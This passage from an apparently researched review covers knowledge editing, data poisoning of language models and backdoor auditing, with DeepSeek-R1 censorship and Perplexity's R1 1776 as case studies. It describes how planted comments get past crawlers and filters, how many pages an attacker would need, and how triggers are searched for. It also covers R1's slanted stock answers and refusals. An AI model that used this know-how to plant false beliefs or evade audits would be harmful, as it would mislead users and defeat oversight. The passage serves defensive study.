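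A model's confidence just after an edit does not reliably predict how long the edit will last. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the probability of the edited answers above 99 per cent. Pre-trained facts had a probability of only about 60 per cent, yet they survived later training better. In one example, Wen and Zhang edited the model to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 99.2 per cent. After two training passes through a set of ordinary web text, the model's three most probable answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

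The true answer, Microsoft, had not returned to the top three. Models that lost an edit usually gave a related answer rather than the original one. Fine-tuning away a malicious edit may therefore leave the user with a different error, and losing a correction won't necessarily bring back the planted falsehood. But a question about which of two states is larger has only one plausible wrong answer, so losing the edit about Texas might well bring back California.

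### Training only some of the layers

If an edit occupies only a few layers, a developer might preserve it by leaving those layers out of later training. Wen and Zhang found some support for this when they used ROME to edit layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers above a chosen point. Edits lasted better as that point moved up, and they lasted as well as pre-trained facts when Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the fortieth. However, this leaves the model fewer weights for learning the new task.

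Cheng and colleagues got a different result. After they made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, training only the edited layers reduced success on CounterFact from 100 to 57.8 per cent. Leaving those layers unchanged and training the others hardly helped, as success still fell to 60.3 per cent.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they trained different layers. In ROME's formula, the layers below an edited matrix compute the key that triggers the new answer. Training those layers can change the key, so the edit may stop working even if the matrix stays the same. Wen and Zhang's cut-off kept the lower layers fixed, while Cheng and colleagues presumably trained them along with the other unedited layers. The studies also used different models and very different numbers of edits.

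Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training only some of the network's layers removes more edits than training all of them. They report that 90.55 per cent of the edits still worked after all the layers were trained, but that figure is identical to their result for GPT2-XL after DoRA. Their main results for Llama 2 after DoRA give 56.9 per cent, which would mean that training all the layers removes about as many edits as training some of them.

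### Finding and reversing an edit

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove malicious edits, so researchers have tried to detect them. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that use a model's internal activity and output probabilities to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones. The classifiers worked reliably on two models and four editing methods, but an auditor has to know which facts to check.

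In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement by examining the edited weights. To reverse an edit, they use singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple matrices ordered from largest to smallest. ROME adds one simple matrix to the weights, and because its effect is strong, it tends to appear among the largest terms. Removing those terms should remove most of the edit.

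Removing the 11 largest terms from the edited matrix restored GPT2-XL's original next token for 94.5 per cent of ROME edits. The best results were about 80 per cent for GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63 per cent for Qwen2.5. AlphaEdit's changes were spread across more terms, and Youssef and colleagues had to remove 2,162 from each edited matrix to restore 64 per cent of the original answers in Llama 3.

They also trained models to reveal the planted answer from the edited weights alone. This method identified 91 to 99 per cent of the answers ROME had inserted from CounterFact, but less than 3 per cent of AlphaEdit's. An attacker's edits would therefore be much harder to trace if they were made with AlphaEdit.

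Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that many edits depend on the same weights. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask, which sets selected weights in an edited matrix to zero. When they applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on, the original answer became more probable than the edited one in 68 to 82 per cent of cases across three models and both ROME and MEMIT. The mask set between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the matrix's weights to zero.

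Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers gives that signal so much weight that it overrides the original fact. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so part of the mask's success may instead come from learning to favour common answers to those kinds of question.

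Wen and Zhang conclude the opposite, that ROME erases old knowledge well, because the original answers rarely came back after fine-tuning. But a fact can remain in the weights even if the model gives some other answer after fine-tuning. If Holmov and colleagues are right, a corrective edit could leave the false belief about California in the weights, and someone with access to them could restore it.

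None of these methods is likely to find a belief that came from poisoned documents, because they detect the concentrated changes that editing makes, whereas pre-training adjusts weights throughout the network.

### Editing before or after alignment

The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, several of them old. Cheng and colleagues also tried a DeepSeek model but left it out because the edits themselves worked so poorly. Most of the fine-tuning taught a specific task, and little of it resembled alignment training, apart from Wen and Zhang's SFT experiments.

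No published study appears to have tested whether edits survive RLHF or DPO. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a form of DPO to make edits, which is a different problem. In theory, edits made before preference training could survive it better than they would survive SFT, because the reference model would contain them and the KL penalty would keep the trained model close to the reference model. But the penalty applies only on the training prompts, which may never mention the edited fact.

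Given this uncertainty, it is safest to align the model before editing it. But *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that even a few dozen edits can weaken the safety of an aligned model, so developers should repeat the safety tests after editing.

Editing is often not the last step, since many developers compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) found that compression damages edits. When compression removed weights from Llama 3 8B, edits generally worked better if the model was compressed before it was edited. When compression stored the weights less precisely instead, the better order depended on the compression method. The paper did not study alignment training, but its results are another reason not to assume that an edit will survive the next change to a model.

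Developers of open models also can't control how users train the models further. They could publish the list of corrected facts with test questions, so that users can recheck those facts after each round of training. The check should track each edit separately, since an unchanged average can hide losses. It should also include some facts the model learned in pre-training, to show how much the later training damaged its knowledge in general.

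A developer who discovers a false claim before alignment could instead correct it by training on varied documents. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models kept naming the true capitals after brief replay, while ROME's edits have often done worse under longer training. But no one seems to have tested both kinds of correction under the same alignment training.

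## Evidence from deployed models

Companies rarely publish their training data, so when a deployed chatbot makes a false claim, outsiders usually can't tell why. The claim may come from planted text, an honest error on many websites or deliberate post-training, or an attacker may have correctly guessed what the model would say anyway. These cases therefore can't isolate a cause the way laboratory experiments can.

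A chatbot's answers also depend on more than its weights. If it searches the web first, it may repeat a false claim from a page it retrieved. Correcting the weights would not prevent this. The company may also filter what users see. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in Chinese models, put 10,030 questions to a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The model clearly refused only 13, but Alibaba's web interface to the same model was much stricter. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned should therefore test the weights directly where possible, with search switched off.

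### From a web comment to a training corpus

Most poisoning experiments put false text straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get it past crawlers and filters that discard most of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would get through. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

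P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured and injectable)

The first is the chance that a page has somewhere to put the text. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the web text in training datasets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them.

The second is the chance that the planted text survives when software converts the page to plain text. The researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with planted questions and answers averaging about 37 words, and 71.9 per cent survived.

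For the third, they applied the filters from Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. Rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 5.5 per cent of the original pages.

Multiplying 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. Earlier research found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 pages already known to have comments. A false belief may need more than 250 documents, because it has to compete with true statements.

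The estimate is probably too high for a real attack. Graf and colleagues simulated the planting to avoid harming real websites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove. In one of their samples, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have an inclusion rate of about 0.03 per cent.

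The figure is also for pages, and a short comment is a small part of a page. If a typical page had 750 words, comments planted on every available page would make up less than 0.01 per cent of the text.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, and planted false claims are more likely than backdoors to survive this step. When Graf and colleagues tested it, planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of documents. A trigger phrase meant to make models comply with harmful requests survived in only 6.7 per cent, and planted gibberish in 1.2 per cent. Rewriting removes odd strings of characters but tends to preserve the meaning of fluent sentences.

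### The same models before and after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text would affect a finished model. They pre-trained small models on web text containing claims that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then applied SFT with chat and safety data that contained none of these claims. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they measured the models before and after SFT.

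They scored preferences as Zhang's team had, by comparing the probabilities of mirror-image answers. The table shows how many percentage points higher poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size when poison made up 0.001 or 0.1 per cent of training tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Before SFT, 0.001% poison | After SFT, 0.001% poison | Before SFT, 0.1% poison | After SFT, 0.1% poison |
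|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the two largest models, SFT removed at least 79 per cent of the effect at both doses. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary alignment training can weaken a planted preference, and the SFT formula gave little reason to expect it. The heavier dose was also very large, at about 52 million tokens on a single pair of companies for the biggest model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' budget allowed roughly a million per pair.

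Some of the apparent loss may come from a change in the test. The researchers questioned each base model in the format of its poisoned text but used the standard chat format after SFT, so a preference tied to the original format could look weaker even if it remained. The results for different formats are consistent with this. In the largest model, poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant still had an effect of 2.6 points after SFT, while the effect of poison without user and assistant labels fell from 18.2 points to −0.3.

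Preferences between brands may also be easier to shift than facts. These models are small, and the trend in the table may not continue in larger ones, since Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern by size in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### DeepSeek-R1's official answers

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides a test at full commercial scale. Soon after its release in January 2025, users noticed that it avoided questions about Chinese politics or gave slanted answers.

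*R1dacted* collects 10,030 English-language questions that R1 censored, excluding any that three other models treated as unsafe. R1 refused outright to answer only 2.7 per cent of them, and gave stock answers favourable to the Chinese government to the other 97.3 per cent. For instance, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

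A refusal makes no claim about the world, so only the stock answers could express an implanted belief, and even they don't seem to. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it censored a question. When the researchers started the reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them where necessary, R1 produced full reasoning and an answer for 97.86 per cent of the questions. It also summarised and translated politically sensitive articles with no sign of censorship.

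R1 had therefore kept much of the information that its stock answers left out, and it used that information in other tasks. The stock answers look more like a trained way of responding than a false belief. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4 per cent of the same questions, which suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's later training. The comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because the researchers had chosen the questions based on R1's failures.

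### Perplexity's attempt at correction

In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 further trained to remove the censorship. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. The company did not disclose where the training answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. This was a form of targeted correction, since Perplexity knew which topics it wanted to change.

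Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in its model card for *R1 1776* and reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning did not suffer. To check for censorship, the company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. The human and model judges looked for evasive or overly sanitised answers, so a fluent answer with false details could have passed.

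*R1dacted* found no censorship in any of R1 1776's 10,030 answers to the direct questions in English. The researchers also compared the accuracy of R1 1776 and the original R1 on a sample of 600 questions, using their opening phrase to get R1 to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and another OpenAI model, o3, did so in 62.5 per cent.

In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, and had only signed the manifesto. The evidence is fairly weak, because no human checked the verdicts and a choice between two answers doesn't show how many errors each contained. Still, it suggests that training a model to speak freely about a subject may not make it accurate.

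The correction was also fragile. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which stored each weight in 16 bits, with a copy compressed to 8 bits to save memory. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, in English and Chinese, while the original refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy skipped its reasoning and declined, as R1 had done.

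Perplexity's customers were affected too. One of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the live service was running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A developer who tested only the uncompressed model would have missed this failure, as well as the damage that compression did to edits in Kolbeinsson and colleagues' experiments.

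### When the question is in Chinese

The correction seems to have worked less well in Chinese. A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 politically sensitive requests, such as one for an essay about censorship under China's Great Firewall. R1 1776 refused many of those phrased in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. He speculated that the model had failed to generalise from one language to another. His results came out in March 2025, before Perplexity's fix, so compression may have contributed to the refusals if he used the company's live service.

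Other users found assertions in place of refusals. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, iliang posted the model's answer to the question "Is Taiwan a country?" The model reasoned at some length, then repeated the official line that Taiwan has always been part of China. Another user replied that nothing in the answer was obviously incorrect and quoted American diplomatic statements to support it. This is a single example, but it shows why political cases are poor evidence about false beliefs. Taiwan's status is disputed, so the model's answer can't be checked as easily as a claim about the area of Texas.

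Some American models also answer differently depending on the language. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The study found Chinese state-controlled media in training datasets. The researchers also pre-trained an open model further on such media, which made its answers about China more positive. They could not run this experiment on the closed commercial models, so for those the link between state media and favourable answers is only a correlation. Favourable answers also don't necessarily contain false claims.

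Refusals complicate these comparisons. The *Nature* audit had a model judge compare the Chinese and English answers to each question, and the judge usually rated a substantive answer as more favourable than a refusal. A model that refused only in English could therefore seem more favourable in Chinese because of the refusal alone. *Model Audit*, which repeated the test on newer models, excluded every question that a model had refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro had refused 22.5 per cent of the prompts in one or both languages, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused 23.8 per cent.

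### Finding a belief that nobody has listed

Perplexity could compile its list of 300 topics because R1's censorship was easy to notice. Targeted correction and knowledge editing both depend on such a list, and a developer who sees a confident false answer about an obscure subject has no reason to add that subject.

Rager and colleagues built a tool to find refused topics that a fixed set of questions would miss. It writes the start of the model's reasoning, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and lets the model continue. It then checks whether the model refuses requests about each item and uses the confirmed items to search for more. On Tulu 3, an open model whose safety data is public, it found more than four-fifths of the 36 topics the developers had trained the model to refuse. The researchers used this tool to discover the problem with the compressed R1 1776.

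However, the tool relies on refusal as a signal. A model that falsely believes California is larger than Texas would readily answer a question about their sizes, and nothing in its response would mark the subject as unusual.

Most other work on finding poisoned models concerns backdoors. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test what an auditor could find. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and doesn't know the trigger.

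The most successful search added each of about 24,000 candidate words or fragments to a set of prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training, so an auditor would have a harder job in practice. Three more sophisticated methods, which used gradients to construct a prompt that would cause the bad behaviour, never recovered the trigger. They found strings that made the model misbehave whether or not anyone had poisoned it.

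The attack closest to an implanted belief has no trigger phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. In the strongest version for each model, 55 to 100 per cent of the answers that discussed him were negative, and the models behaved almost normally on other subjects. Searching for suspicious words doesn't help, because the trigger is the subject itself. Asking about Musk reveals the problem at once, but an auditor with no reason to check that subject may never ask.

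The study found that poisoning can spread to neighbouring subjects, which might help an auditor who doesn't know which subject was targeted. A model with a backdoor trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 per cent of cases. If false beliefs spread in a similar way, questions about nearby subjects might reveal them, but a false fact may stay more contained than a backdoor attached to a name.

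Second, poisoning changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 points, while average scores across the general benchmarks changed by no more than about 2.5 points. Models with planted negative opinions did better on TruthfulQA than clean ones. The researchers suggest treating an unusual score as a warning sign, but they detected the change by comparing each model with a clean copy that had the same training, and their auditor doesn't have that copy. In *Layer of Truth*, TruthfulQA scores weren't a reliable sign of poisoning either.

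A developer might instead try to remove poison without finding it, by deleting parts of the network on the assumption that useful knowledge is more widely spread. Hughes and colleagues had some success with this against backdoors that disabled refusals. Removing half of the attention heads roughly halved the attack's success rate, from about 21 to 10 per cent, but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. The approach failed against planted negativity. After they removed 90 per cent of the network's components or weights, the model did no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet its negative responses had risen from 46 per cent to between 61 and 81 per cent.

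Developers can do more before training begins. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from web pages or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. None of these measures requires anyone to know which claim is false. But they would discard honest discussion along with the poisoned text, and they would not help a model that has already learned from that text.
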